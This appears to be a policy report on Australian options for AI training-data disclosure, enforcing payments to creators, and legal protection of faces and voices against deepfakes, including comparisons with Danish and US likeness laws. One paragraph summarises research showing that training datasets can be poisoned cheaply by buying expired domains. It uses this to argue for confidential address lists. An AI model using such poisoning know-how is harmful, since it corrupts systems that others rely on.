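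Confidential disclosure would deal with most of this. A company could give a regulator its full record, and the regulator could tell a copyright owner only whether a particular work was in it. OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement in a lawsuit, letting authors' lawyers inspect training data on a secure computer without internet access. An Australian regulator would need skilled staff and strong security, because a leak would hurt the companies and might expose personal information. The regulator would also need power to audit the records, since an owner couldn't tell whether a "no" was false.

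The companies also object that nobody can read billions of web pages and note who wrote each one. But software can search the pages without knowing who wrote them. *OLMoTrace* (Liu et al., 2025) describes a tool that finds exact matches between a model's answer and several trillion tokens of training text within seconds. The tool comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its models' training data. A company could use the same technique to answer owners' questions, at a small cost compared with training.

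Security is the least familiar objection, and it has some merit. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), found that some image datasets were published as lists of web addresses, and that some of the domain names had expired. They calculated that an attacker could buy enough of these domains for US$60 to replace 0.01 per cent of the images with harmful ones. It would therefore be risky to publish a full list of addresses that a company plans to visit again, though a list of books would not carry this risk. A regulator could also keep the addresses confidential.

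A reversed burden of proof would give companies a reason to cooperate. Under the TRAIN Act, a bill before the United States Congress, an owner who believes in good faith that a developer used her work could demand the relevant records. If the developer refused, a court would presume it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. In December 2025, French senators proposed a broader presumption that would apply whenever there was some indication that an AI company had used a work.

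A presumption that a work was used in training would be fair to a company that trained its own model and can search its own records, but much less fair to a small business that adapted someone else's model and has never seen the original dataset. Parliament could let that business rely on a signed statement from its supplier. The presumption would also be easier to defend if an owner first had to show some evidence, such as a suspicious chatbot answer, because nobody could then claim for a million works at once.

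Britain has been more cautious. Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* collected 10,463 signatures for a legal duty to disclose the works used in training, but in August 2026 the government only repeated its offer to look at best practice as part of a wider review. In October, Caroline Dinenage wrote to the minister for creative industries to ask when the government would publish that review.

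### When ignoring the scheme is cheaper

Suppose a fictional AI company, Corella, earns A$20 billion a year worldwide, including A$400 million in Australia. A payment scheme charges it 5 per cent of its Australian revenue, or A$20 million a year. Corella might not be caught if it doesn't pay, so the table shows the average cost of ignoring the scheme for a year, excluding legal fees and damage to its reputation.

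| Penalty if caught | Cost if caught | Average cost, 50% chance of being caught | Average cost, 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine of A$10 million, fee forgiven | A$10m | A$5m | A$2m |
| Unpaid fee only | A$20m | A$10m | A$4m |
| Unpaid fee plus A$10 million | A$30m | A$15m | A$6m |
| Unpaid fee plus 10% of Australian revenue | A$60m | A$30m | A$12m |
| Unpaid fee plus three times that fee | A$80m | A$40m | A$16m |
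| Unpaid fee plus 3% of worldwide revenue | A$620m | A$310m | A$124m |

Corella saves money by ignoring the scheme whenever doing so costs less than A$20 million on average. A fixed fine of A$10 million is never enough to make it comply, though the same fine would ruin a start-up. If the chance of being caught is 20 per cent, only the fine based on worldwide revenue is large enough.

Disclosure can deter non-payment as much as a larger fine can. If Corella must still pay the fee when caught, and the chance of being caught is 20 per cent, the fine has to exceed A$80 million to deter it. If good records and audits raised that chance to 80 per cent, a fine of just over A$5 million would be enough.

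The maximum penalty for a company under Australian competition law is already A$50 million or three times the benefit it gained, whichever is greater. If a court can't work out the benefit, it can use 30 per cent of the company's Australian turnover instead. For Corella the maximum would be A$60 million, but courts usually impose less, and companies' lawyers know this. A fine based on worldwide revenue would be a far stronger deterrent, though it would look out of proportion to a A$20 million debt and would probably provoke the US government, which has threatened tariffs over other countries' digital taxes.

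Fines go to the government, while damages go to creators. Parliament could set minimum damages for each work, as American law does. At A$500 a work, 300,000 works would cost Corella A$150 million. Parliament could also make the unpaid fee a debt to a collecting society, which could sue once on behalf of all the creators, without proving that Corella had infringed any particular copyright. Without one of these changes, damages would deter very little, because few creators can afford to sue.

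In December 2024 the government announced a charge on large digital platforms that would shrink as they signed deals with Australian news publishers, so that they would save nothing by refusing to deal. A similar charge on AI companies' Australian revenue wouldn't require anyone to prove that a company had used a particular work. But it wouldn't show who should receive the money, so disclosure would still matter for dividing it.

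### Conditions on selling and training

Parliament could instead forbid companies to sell an AI service in Australia until they had joined the scheme and filed their training records. If Corella makes A$100 million a year in profit from Australian customers, it has a strong reason to pay A$20 million to keep them. If the scheme cost more than that profit, Corella would do better to leave, and Australians would lose the service. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week in February 2021 over the law on paying publishers, which showed that a large platform might withdraw a service.

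A condition on training in Australia would be easier to enforce, because a data centre is hard to move and needs local approvals. According to Xinhua, the committee's October letter had already proposed one such condition, early access to models for security agencies. But companies do little training in Australia now, and an expensive condition would give them another reason to train elsewhere.

### Companies with no Australian office

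Copyright infringement depends on where the copying happens, but Parliament can impose a duty on any company that sells in Australia, wherever it is based. The European Union does this by requiring a summary of training data. Companies must comply regardless of where they trained the model, so that those based in Europe aren't at a disadvantage, according to Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025). Most foreign developers must also appoint a representative in the European Union, which gives the regulator a local contact.

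Australia has applied its laws to foreign companies in other fields. Since 2017, foreign companies have had to collect goods and services tax on digital products they sell to Australians. In the same year, the Full Federal Court upheld an A$3 million penalty against Valve, an American computer game seller with no office in Australia, for misleading Australian customers about refunds.

Collecting the money can be harder than winning the case. Valve had a reason to pay because it wanted to keep its Australian customers. But Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, had already stopped serving Australia when the privacy regulator ordered it to delete Australians' pictures in 2021. The regulator stopped pursuing Clearview in August 2024, although nobody outside the company knew whether it had complied with the order.

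The form of the penalty also affects whether it can be collected overseas. Most American states have a law that lets their courts enforce a foreign judgment for money, but not a foreign fine or tax. An Australian collecting society that won a judgment for unpaid licence fees would therefore have a better chance of collecting in California than an Australian regulator that had imposed a fine. The government could also make app stores and Australian business customers withhold part of what they pay a company that hasn't joined the scheme, before the money leaves the country. App stores already handle goods and services tax for many of the foreign developers who sell through them.

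None of these measures affects a developer that gives its model away. An Australian start-up can download a free Chinese model and build a product on it without paying the developer. Parliament could make the start-up pay creators instead. In 2024 the Copyright Agency supported a law requiring payment to Australians for training done overseas when products available in Australia use the resulting model. The start-up wouldn't know what the model was trained on, so the law would have to either charge it a flat rate or exempt it if it chose a model whose developer had already paid.

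## What protects a face or voice in Australia today

Copyright protects a recording of a voice or a photograph of a face, but not the voice or face itself. If an insurer plays an old recording of an actor in an advertisement without permission, it infringes the copyright in the recording. But if it instead uses AI to generate new lines in the actor's voice, it might not be copying any protected work.

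Wolters Kluwer's *Protecting Human Voices in the Age of AI*, which summarises a paper by Tamika Mansell and Rita Matulionyte, explains that a voice clone is a new output based on patterns a model has learned, whereas copyright infringement requires a copy of the recording. Somebody probably copied recordings to build the clone, but Australian copyright law does not apply if they did so overseas. If they did so in Australia, the claim often belongs to the producer who owns the recordings.

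Deepfake pictures raise the same problem. Someone who objects to one under copyright law has to prove that it reproduces a substantial part of a protected work, or that its maker used such a work without permission. HSF Kramer's *Facing the facade* (2024) notes that this is hard to prove when outsiders cannot see how the system made the image.

Australians have no general right to stop others from making money out of their name or face, unlike people in some American states. Mallesons calls the belief that they do a common misconception. They have to rely on several other claims, most of which require that an imitation also mislead customers, damage a reputation, invade someone's privacy or amount to abuse.

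### Performers' rights

Part XIA of the Copyright Act lets performers stop people from recording or broadcasting their live performances without consent. Performers also have moral rights in the sound of their performances.

These rights apply only to a performance that the person actually gave. According to a New England Times article about a clone of Senator Jacqui Lambie's voice, moral rights could apply to the original audio clip but not to a deepfake. For example, a singer can use these rights to object if someone distorts her recording, but not if someone uses a computer to generate a new song in her voice.

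### Passing off and misleading conduct

Passing off is a claim the courts developed to protect business reputations. In *The human voice, Gen-AI and Australian law*, Wolbers and Fairbairn (2025) explain that the claimant must prove a reputation in the relevant market, a misrepresentation, and actual or likely damage to the commercial value of that reputation. For a cloned voice, they think the claimant needs a reputation in the sound of the voice. A singer or podcaster may have one, but a famous surgeon probably does not.

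In *Henderson v Radio Corporation* (1960), two professional ballroom dancers sued in New South Wales after their photograph appeared on the cover of a dance music record. They won because buyers would think they had recommended the record. The court accepted that losing the chance to charge for a recommendation was damage, which should help an actor whose voice an advertiser has used without paying.

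An advertiser can be liable even if it doesn't use the real person. In *Pacific Dunlop v Hogan* (1989), a shoe company parodied the knife scene from *Crocodile Dundee* with a different actor. Paul Hogan won because many viewers would assume he had agreed to the advertisement. But the long jumper Gary Honey lost a case over an airline poster that showed him in mid-jump, because the court did not think people would take it as an endorsement of the airline.

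The Australian Consumer Law covers much of the same conduct. Section 18 prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce, and section 29 prohibits false claims that someone has approved or sponsored a product. A claimant can get an injunction without proving damage to a reputation. The ACCC can also sue, and can seek penalties under section 29. But the conduct must still be commercial and likely to mislead people.

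The closest case on voices is *CBS Records v Telmak* (1987), about an album of soundalike recordings called "Chart Sounds 16 Hit Songs No 1". The record companies argued that the packaging implied the original artists were singing. Wolbers and Fairbairn report that the Federal Court found a serious question to be tried, but the parties settled before a final judgment.

Honest labelling could have defeated that claim, and Wolters Kluwer expects passing off to fail if a disclaimer shows that a voice is synthetic. But a disclaimer may not be enough in advertisements. Some actors now license clones of their own voices, so a listener who is told that a voice is AI-generated may still think the actor agreed to its use.

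### Defamation

People can sue for defamation without being famous or in business. They must prove that someone published the material to at least one other person, that it identifies them, and that it would damage their reputation among ordinary people. Since 2021 most states have also required them to prove that the harm is serious.

Manipulated audio can be defamatory. In 1997 a satirist cut up recordings of the politician Pauline Hanson to make a song in which she seemed to make sexual statements about herself. She got an injunction to stop the ABC from playing it, and the Queensland Court of Appeal upheld the injunction in 1998.

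But a clear explanation can defeat a defamation claim. A British newspaper printed pictures that put the faces of Anne Charleston and Ian Smith, actors in the Australian soap opera *Neighbours*, on the bodies of pornographic models. The article said that the makers of a computer game had produced the pictures without the actors' consent. Charleston and Smith lost in the House of Lords in 1995, because someone who read the whole article would not think they had posed. If Australian courts followed this reasoning, a deepfake with a prominent label could humiliate someone without defaming them.

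### The privacy tort

Since June 2025 Australians have been able to sue under a federal statute for a serious invasion of privacy. The claimant must show that someone intentionally or recklessly intruded on their seclusion or misused information about them, that they could reasonably expect privacy, and that the invasion was serious. They do not have to prove any loss. The court then weighs the claimant's privacy against other public interests, such as free expression.

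The tort covers false information, so it could be useful against deepfakes. But a court may be hard to persuade that a fake scene invades privacy if it shows nothing intimate. The statute also exempts journalists in their professional work and anyone under 18, so a student can't use it against a classmate under 18 who makes a fake video. In an early case, *Kurraba Group v Williams* (2025), a New South Wales judge granted a temporary injunction against a man running an online campaign against a property developer and one of its executives.

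### Sexual deepfakes and removal notices

The law is strongest against sexual deepfakes. Since 2024, sharing sexual material depicting an adult without their consent has been a federal crime, whether or not the material is fake. The maximum sentence is six years in prison, according to The Nightly's *Survivors and advocates plea for Labor’s deepfake pornography laws to go further*. Prosecutors must prove that the accused knew the person did not consent, or was reckless about whether they did. The federal offence covers sharing, though some states, including Victoria, also criminalise making the material.

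Victims can also complain to the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, which can order websites to remove intimate images. The scheme covers both real and synthetic images (eSafety, 2024). The regulator can also take offenders to court. *Addressing deepfake image-based abuse*, published by eSafety, describes its case against a man who had created such images. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered the man, Anthony Rotondo, to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfakes of prominent Australian women.

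For non-sexual fakes of adults, eSafety must use its scheme for serious online abuse. To act under the scheme, eSafety must conclude that an ordinary person would think the material was probably intended to cause serious harm, and would find it menacing, harassing or offensive. Ordinary distress doesn't count as serious harm. The test for bullying of children is easier to meet. Senator Fatima Payman's *Online Safety Amendment (Broadening Adult Cyber Abuse Protections) Bill 2026*, introduced in March, would lower the threshold for adults.

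On 25 November 2026, the day after the committee tabled its report, Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act. The Act will require platforms to detect and reduce the risks of serious harm to users (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). The government's September draft included take-down notices for fake nude material (Department of Infrastructure, 2026, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*). The law firm Lander & Rogers noted that eSafety would also be able to make app stores and search engines remove apps used mainly to create such material.

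The new duty is less useful to someone who wants a particular non-sexual video taken down. The Department of Infrastructure's *Digital duty of care for Australia* (2026) said the duty would complement eSafety's complaint schemes, not replace them.

### An actor, a session singer and a nurse

The table applies these laws to three invented people. A well-known actor hears a clone of her voice in an advertisement for pet insurance. A session singer hears an imitation of her voice in a new song that does not mention her. A nurse with no public profile finds a non-sexual fake video of herself online.

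| Claim | Actor | Session singer | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Fails if the clone speaks new lines | Fails against the new vocal | Possible if the video reuses a picture she took |
| Performers' rights | Fails; she did not perform the lines | Fails; she did not sing the song | Fails; there was no performance |
| Passing off and consumer law | Probably succeeds | Fails; nobody is misled | Fails; there is no commercial use |
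| Defamation | Possible if the product is disreputable | Fails; her reputation is unharmed | Succeeds if people believe something seriously damaging |
| Privacy tort | Weak | Weak | Arguable, especially in an intimate setting |
| Sexual deepfake offence | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| eSafety removal | Unlikely | Unlikely | Only if the video is abusive enough |

The actor narrates a popular wildlife series, and the insurer runs its advertisement on radio without naming her or mentioning AI. Listeners who recognise her voice will probably assume she took the job, as viewers did with Hogan. If she would normally charge A$50,000, that fee is a sensible starting point for damages. She may also be able to get an injunction.

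The insurer might not have broken any broadcasting rule. The Australian Association of Voice Actors says in *Generative-AI & the Australian Arts* (2026) that the commercial radio code of February 2026 exempts advertisements from its AI disclosure requirements. The exemption would not protect the insurer under consumer law, and the lack of a disclosure would help the actor show that listeners were misled.

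Her claim would be much weaker if she were less well known. Thousands of people may hear a voice actor every day on telephone menus and in training videos without knowing who she is. If they don't connect the voice with a particular person, they can't think she endorses the insurance. The insurer avoids paying a fee in both cases, but probably only the well-known actor can recover it.

The session singer has an even bigger problem. A producer has trained a voice model on her isolated vocals and used it to release a song with new words and a new tune, crediting the vocal to AI. Her colleagues recognise the voice at once, and he has no need to hire her again. But he has not misled listeners, damaged her reputation or revealed anything private, and losing work to an imitation of her voice does not by itself give her a legal claim.

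If the producer copied the singer's recordings in Australia to train the model, he probably infringed copyright, but the record label normally holds that claim and could license the recordings to him instead of suing. She could have negotiated a ban on cloning when she signed her contract, and Wolbers and Fairbairn advise performers to check their agreements for such uses. The contract would bind the label but not a stranger who had downloaded the recordings.

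She would have a better case if the producer had released the song under her name. Wolbers and Fairbairn cite a newspaper report of AI songs appearing on real artists' profiles on Spotify and other streaming services. A false credit can mislead listeners, although an obscure singer would still have to prove she had a reputation.

The strength of the nurse's defamation claim depends on what the video shows. If a former friend posts a realistic fake of her stealing drugs from a hospital and her employer suspends her, she has a strong claim. If the video shows her dancing badly in her uniform, her colleagues may laugh without thinking less of her, and she would struggle to prove serious harm to her reputation.

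The privacy tort may be her best chance of suing over the dance video. She could argue that the friend misused information about her by making a record of something she never did. A court might accept this more readily if the fake showed her in her bedroom than in the street.

eSafety warned the committee about almost exactly this situation. Its submission said that a non-sexual face swap or fake dance video "may still cause deep distress", but that eSafety might be unable to seek its removal, according to The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026). If the friend had made a sexual deepfake instead, the nurse could have asked eSafety to remove it, and the friend could have gone to prison.

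Copyright might help the nurse more. If the friend animated one of her selfies, she owns the copyright because she took the picture, and she could send the platform a copyright complaint. The friend might reply that the video was a parody, which can be fair dealing. If somebody else took the picture, that person would normally have to complain for her.

Senator David Pocock said in November 2025 that Australians have very little recourse against deepfakes that aren't sexually explicit, according to Biometric Update's *Australian MP wants to follow Denmark*. His assessment is about right for the session singer and the nurse with the dance video, but too pessimistic for the actor, who has a good case under existing law.

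### Evidence of harm

Voice cloning is cheap and can be convincing. Potter reports in *AI deepfakes threaten democracy and people’s identities. ‘Personality rights’ could help* that ABC News Verify cloned Lambie's voice, with her permission, for about A$100 before the 2025 federal election. Wolters Kluwer describes how residents of Burnie, in Tasmania, heard the clone promise to move the National Cabinet to their state, and many responded favourably to Lambie. The exercise showed that a clone could fool people, but it was not designed to measure how often.

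Financial harm from fake endorsements is better documented. In March 2022 the ACCC sued Meta over Facebook advertisements that used well-known Australians to promote cryptocurrency scams, and said one person had lost more than A$650,000. In 2023 its Scamwatch service received almost 400 reports of fake online trading platforms, with losses of more than A$8 million. These losses are self-reported, so the total leaves out victims who did not come forward, and it includes scams that did not use a deepfake. The headline figure in 2GB's radio item *'Costing millions'* (2026) is for voice-cloning scams, but a headline is much weaker evidence than a count of reports.

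Scammers are already breaking the law, so the main difficulty is finding them and holding them liable. The mining magnate Andrew Forrest, whose name and likeness appeared in investment scams on Facebook, sued Meta in the United States.

A Senate committee heard in 2024 that victims of sexual deepfakes had suffered panic attacks and been afraid to leave their homes. eSafety told the same inquiry that explicit deepfakes had increased by as much as 550 per cent a year since 2019. That yearly rate seems to be a mistake, because a 2023 study by the company Home Security Heroes found a 550 per cent rise over the whole four years, and it counted deepfake videos worldwide. In October 2026 eSafety reported a growing number of incidents in which teenage boys made sexual deepfakes of girls from publicly available photographs. It had helped introduce a reporting system in schools.

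Performers have reported a different harm, losing work to imitations of themselves. In June 2026 their union, the Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance (MEAA), said several members had alleged that AI copies of their voices had displaced them. These allegations come from a small number of people, but they describe the same loss as the session singer's. MEAA's *National Cultural Policy* (2026), a submission to the government's cultural policy review, asks for moral rights against unauthorised replicas.

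The union's larger survey, of more than 700 actors, musicians, journalists and other workers in 2025, does not show how common such cases are. Of those who said their image, work or voice had been used to train AI, 78 per cent had neither agreed nor been paid, according to MEAA's *Government urged to act on AI and stop theft*. But that group includes journalists whose articles trained a chatbot as well as actors whose voices trained a clone. More than half of all respondents did not know whether AI companies had used their work. The union was campaigning for regulation at the time, and its survey may have attracted people who were already worried. An earlier survey of 394 members, described in AAP's *Actors, writers, voice artists call for urgent AI laws*, asked mainly about their concerns.

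AAVA says, without giving figures, that voice actors have already lost many of the jobs where they used to learn their trade, such as regional radio, online training and on-hold messages. A company can do much of this work with an invented voice that resembles no particular person, so stronger protection against cloning would not bring all of those jobs back.

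## How a new right over likeness could work

A new right over likeness would matter most to people like the session singer with the cloned voice and the nurse in the fake dance video, who have no good claim in Australia today. Whether it helped them would depend on how Parliament defined it, and other legislatures have defined such rights quite differently.

### Four laws and bills

On 8 October 2026 the Danish culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill against sharing realistic digital imitations of people without their consent. She hoped it would take effect at the new year (B.T., *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer*, 2026). The bill follows a broad political agreement reached in June 2025 (Euronews, *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes*, 2026). The culture ministry had given its reasons in an earlier *Draft act amending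 the Copyright Act*, which was meant to take effect on 1 July 2026. The European Commission issued an opinion on that draft in February (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission issued opinion on Danish Bill amending Copyright Act*), so the October bill may differ from it in places.

Tennessee already has a law of this kind, the ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act), which came into force in July 2024 and added voices to an older state law on names and pictures. The NO FAKES bill would create a right against digital replicas throughout the United States. Members of both parties reintroduced it in April 2025, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027.

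Senator David Pocock introduced the My Face, My Rights bill in November 2025. It would let people complain to the eSafety Commissioner about deepfakes of themselves, sexual or not, and sue whoever shared them. The bill has not passed, and private senators' bills rarely pass without government support.

The Danish column below follows the ministry's draft, and the NO FAKES column follows the 2025 text.

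| Choice | Denmark | ELVIS Act | NO FAKES | My Face, My Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill; minister wants it in force at the new year | In force | Bill | Bill |
| Features | Appearance, voice, movements | Name, photograph, voice, likeness | Voice and visual likeness | Face and voice |
| People | Everyone, with a further right for performers | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| Forbidden acts | Publishing | Publishing, use in advertising, supplying some tools | Publishing, supplying some tools | Sharing |
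| Consent | Specific and informed; the person can withdraw it | Prior consent | Signed licence with a time limit | Consent of the person shown |
| Sale | Consent and later use can pass by contract | Yes, outright | Licence only during life | No property right to sell |
| After death | 50 years | 10 years, then for as long as commercial use continues | 10 years, renewable up to 70 if use continues | Aimed at living people |
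| Who is liable | Publisher; platforms have duties under EU law | Publisher, toolmaker | Publisher, platform, toolmaker | Sharer; platform that ignores a removal notice |

### Deception or lack of permission

For the session singer, the most important choice is whether the law forbids deceiving people or using a likeness without permission.

The Danish draft focuses mainly on deception. It covers only imitations realistic enough to be confused with the real person. The ministry's notes suggest that a clone with discreet fangs or elf ears might still be realistic, while one with neon green skin and pink eyes probably would not. The right does not cover a digital portrait that looks like a painting or, generally, an imitation clearly labelled as digital.

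The singer might well lose in Denmark, because the producer who cloned her voice credited it to AI. She would have a better case under NO FAKES, which covers any highly realistic replica that people can readily identify as a particular person. A disclaimer is no defence under that bill. The producer could still argue that only the singer's colleagues recognise the voice, and a court would then have to decide how many people would have to recognise it.

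A law against deception restricts less speech than one requiring permission, because anyone can avoid liability by labelling a replica honestly. But a label does not help a performer who has lost work to a replica of herself. Parliament could make a clear label a defence unless the replica does commercial work that the person might have been paid to do. A satirist could then publish a labelled replica of a politician, but a producer would need a singer's permission to use a replica of her voice on a commercial recording.

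The Danish approach suits the nurse better. A realistic video of her dancing could infringe her right even if it did not damage her reputation or show anything intimate. She would not have to prove that her former friend meant harm, since the draft also covers careless sharing.

### Which features and which people

British actors are asking for protection of their appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement. Mannerisms are the riskiest of these to protect, because a comedian should not own a way of raising an eyebrow, and a law that listed each feature separately might invite such claims. The Danish draft would protect a single feature only if an imitation of it would by itself make people think of the real person. The ministry gives the example of a distinctive voice.

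A right for performers alone would be easier to pass and would cover much of the lost work, but it would leave out non-performers such as the nurse. The actors' union Equity (2026) called for a wider right in September, when its general secretary, Paul Fleming, said the risks of unauthorised replicas "are there for anyone". Performers are more exposed than most people because so many recordings of them are available to copy.

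Denmark's approach is to create two rights. Section 73a protects everyone's physical characteristics. Section 65a protects performances, so it would cover a fake recording of an author reading a novel aloud. A fake television interview with the same author would fall under Section 73a, because an interview is not a performance.

The performers' right provides stronger financial remedies. Someone who intentionally or negligently infringes it must pay a reasonable fee for the use and compensation for any further harm. For everyone else, the draft leaves compensation to ordinary civil law. But the performers' right applies only to nationals and residents of the European Economic Area, so an Australian actor living in Sydney would have only the general right in Denmark.

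### Making, publishing and supplying tools

None of the four makes it unlawful to create a replica for private use. Under the Danish notes, people may even show one at a private party. Exempting private use protects a teenager who experiments with software at home and keeps the law out of people's private files. But a fake that circulates among a nurse's colleagues in a small chat group may never reach "the public", and so may not be covered. An Australian law could cover sharing a replica with anyone except the person it depicts, with an exception for trivial cases.

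A law against publishing unauthorised likenesses does little when the publisher is anonymous or overseas, so American legislators also covered toolmakers. The ELVIS Act covers tools whose primary purpose or function is to produce someone's likeness without permission. NO FAKES is narrower and covers only products designed mainly to make replicas of specifically identified people. An app with a button for each famous singer would qualify. A general program that can clone any voice from a short recording probably would not, although most people who want to clone an ordinary person's voice would use one.

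A broader rule would reach general tools but could also punish their makers for what a few customers do. Many people have good reasons to clone a voice, including patients who are about to lose their own. Parliament could instead require cloning services to check that the speaker has agreed, for example by having the speaker read a random sentence aloud. Such a check wouldn't stop someone who runs free software on a home computer.

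The Danish draft says its rules are meant mainly to trigger platforms' existing duties under the European Union's Digital Services Act to deal with illegal content. It would also let courts order an imitation's removal from the medium where it appeared. It provides no fines or prison sentences for infringing either right, though Danish criminal law already punishes some harmful fakes as identity theft or defamation.

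Pocock's bill relies on a regulator, eSafety, which could order the removal of a deepfake. Penalties would be up to A$165,000 for an individual who shared it and A$825,000 for a company that ignored a notice. For the nurse, a free complaint would be much more useful than a right to sue a former friend who may have no money. A law built around complaints is less suited to the session singer, who would want a fee as well as removal. The bill would also let people sue for emotional harm, but the singer has lost work.

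### Consent, sale and death

Under the Danish draft, consent must be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous, so a ticked box deep in an employment contract may not be enough. Whoever publishes the imitation must prove that they obtained consent. A person can withdraw consent at any time, but only for future publication.

Withdrawing consent may be expensive. If a singer licenses her voice to an advertiser for three years and withdraws consent after one, the contract still stands. The advertiser could claim whatever contract law allows, which might be more than she was paid.

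The ELVIS Act treats likeness as property that its owner can sell outright. NO FAKES forbids a sale during the person's life but allows licences. A licence must be in writing, describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms, and last no more than ten years for an adult or five for a child. These limits protect people from signing away their likeness early in their careers for the rest of their working lives. They also reduce what a buyer will pay, and a film studio planning a long series may dislike renegotiating partway through.

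The Danish ministry put the new rights in the Copyright Act, partly because that act already governs much of the material people use to make imitations. Bernt Hugenholtz, a copyright professor at the University of Amsterdam, called this the "wrong legal framework". Kulturudvalget (2025), the Danish parliament's culture committee, put the criticism to the minister and said it seemed paradoxical to use copyright, which traditionally helps people share and exploit creative work through licences and payment, for a bill meant to stop sharing.

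Under the draft, extended collective licensing could apply to imitations of performances, so a collecting society might license clones on behalf of actors who had never joined it. The ministry expected that it would sometimes be too difficult to get each performer's permission. It excluded the general right that covers everyone from such licences because a person's characteristics are so closely linked to their personality. That reasoning applies equally well to an actor's voice, so an Australian drafter would do better to exclude both rights.

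Protecting the dead as well could spare relatives the distress of seeing a clone and stop convincing fakes of historical figures from misleading the public. The Danish ministry limited this protection to 50 years after death because it thought permanent protection would restrict expression too much. But Section 73a doesn't specify who may consent for a dead person. If Australia copied it, anyone making a realistic replica of Bob Hawke, who died in 2019, would need permission until the end of 2069 without knowing whom to ask.

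The American rules, which extend protection only if somebody keeps using the likeness, would suit Australia poorly. In many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities, people avoid showing the image or playing the voice of someone who has died. A family that followed this custom would lose the right sooner than a family that sold merchandise with the person's image on it.

### The British campaign

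The British government planned to consult on digital replicas in summer 2026. It had not started by 13 October, when Caroline Dinenage asked the minister for creative industries for a start date. She gave him until 30 October to reply.

A month after that deadline, actors were still asking the government to support the right at all. On 30 November Equity published an open letter to the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, calling for "personality rights" against unauthorised replicas. Judi Dench, Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet and Ian McKellen were among the signatories, according to Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026). Reports differ on how many people signed. Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) gives both Equity's figure of more than 5,000 members and The Guardian's "more than two dozen", which may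 include only the famous names. Bryant (2026), in *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*, puts the total above 6,000.

The signatories want the right to cover politicians and the public as well as performers. According to The News International's *Why are British actors angry over AI companies?* (2026), they also accuse AI companies of "industrial-scale theft of artistic works" to train their models. A right over likeness would not address the use of artistic works in training.

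British law already gives people some protection over their likenesses. Rihanna won a passing-off case in England over T-shirts that carried her picture, and sharing sexual deepfakes is a crime there. The letter therefore overstates the problem in a line quoted by Inquisitr, "currently, there are no protections in place". But British law has much the same gap as Australian law for an honestly labelled, non-sexual clone.

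### What contracts can and cannot do

Equity was also seeking protection by contract. In November it reached a three-year deal covering performers' digital likeness with Pact, which represents British film and television producers. The union recommended acceptance, and almost 8,000 members could vote until noon on 30 November, the day of the open letter. Creamer (2026), in *Equity secures AI protections for performers*, reports that Fleming called the deal's terms "the best AI provisions in the business", though a union leader could be expected to praise it during the ballot. Creamer does not report any rules on consent to replicas or rates of pay for them. The deal's pay rises, 24 per cent for the biggest films and 9 per cent for television, are not specific to replicas.

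The American actors' union's 2023 contract with the Hollywood studios shows how such terms can work. A studio that scans an actor during a film and later uses the replica in new scenes of the same film must get her consent, describe the intended use, and pay her for the days she would have worked if she had performed those scenes herself.

That formula would be hard to write into a statute for everyone, because the nurse has no daily rate for dancing. A contract can set prices for a particular industry and specify who stores a scan and when they must delete it, and the parties can change the terms when it expires. A union can also enforce the contract, so each actor doesn't have to go to court.

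Equity's deal can't stop a stranger in another country from cloning an actor's voice, and it doesn't require platforms to remove the result. It doesn't help people outside the industry, and it may not help a voice actor who records telephone menus for a small business that isn't party to the deal. Only a statute can cover all these people or make an unfair contract term void.

### Performers pressed to sign

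A new right could make things worse for some performers by giving employers something new to demand. Kathy Bowrey has observed that publishers already ask authors for rights in their image and voice, which suggests that the risk is real. A young actor who refuses a standard clause signing over the right may lose the part to someone who accepts it. If she signs, the studio would in practice control a right that was meant to give her control.

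The ELVIS Act is especially open to this objection because it lets people sell the right. It also lets a record company with an exclusive contract sue over its artist's voice. That can help an artist who could not afford to sue, but the company may care more about protecting its own recordings than getting her the best fee.

The best reply is to limit what people can sign. Parliament could ban outright sales of the right, cap the length of licences and require a separate signature for each kind of use. It could also ban employers from requiring a general cloning licence as a condition of a job. NO FAKES exempts licences from some of its limits if they fall under a union agreement that covers replicas, on the sensible assumption that a union can protect its members better than a standard rule can.

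No drafting can entirely remove the pressure on actors to consent. If an employer asks an actor for a valid two-year licence and ten others want the job, she is not very free to refuse. But without any right, an employer with a lawful source of recordings could clone her voice and offer her nothing.

### Satire, news and biography

A right over likeness gives politicians a new way to suppress criticism. Stampe's own experience shows why it is hard to separate satire from misuse. Someone used a picture from her profile to make a video in which she appeared to speak. She told B.T. that she found it very intrusive, even if it ended with the word "satire" or appeared on a satirical page. She accepted that Denmark has a strong tradition of satire and said the courts would have to decide when satire was only an excuse.

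The Danish draft exempts imitations that are mainly satire, parody, social criticism or similar. The exemption does not cover misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The ministry's examples are a realistic fake police chief urging people to take the law into their own hands and a fake celebrity telling people to make particular financial transactions. The courts would also consider who the target is, since politicians must tolerate more than private citizens.

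The nurse's former friend might claim this exemption by calling the dance video a joke, but he would have to show that viewers could tell it was one. The ministry wants the joke to be clear from both the picture and the soundtrack, because many people watch videos without sound. Nothing in a convincing video of a nurse dancing in her uniform would show those people that it was a joke.

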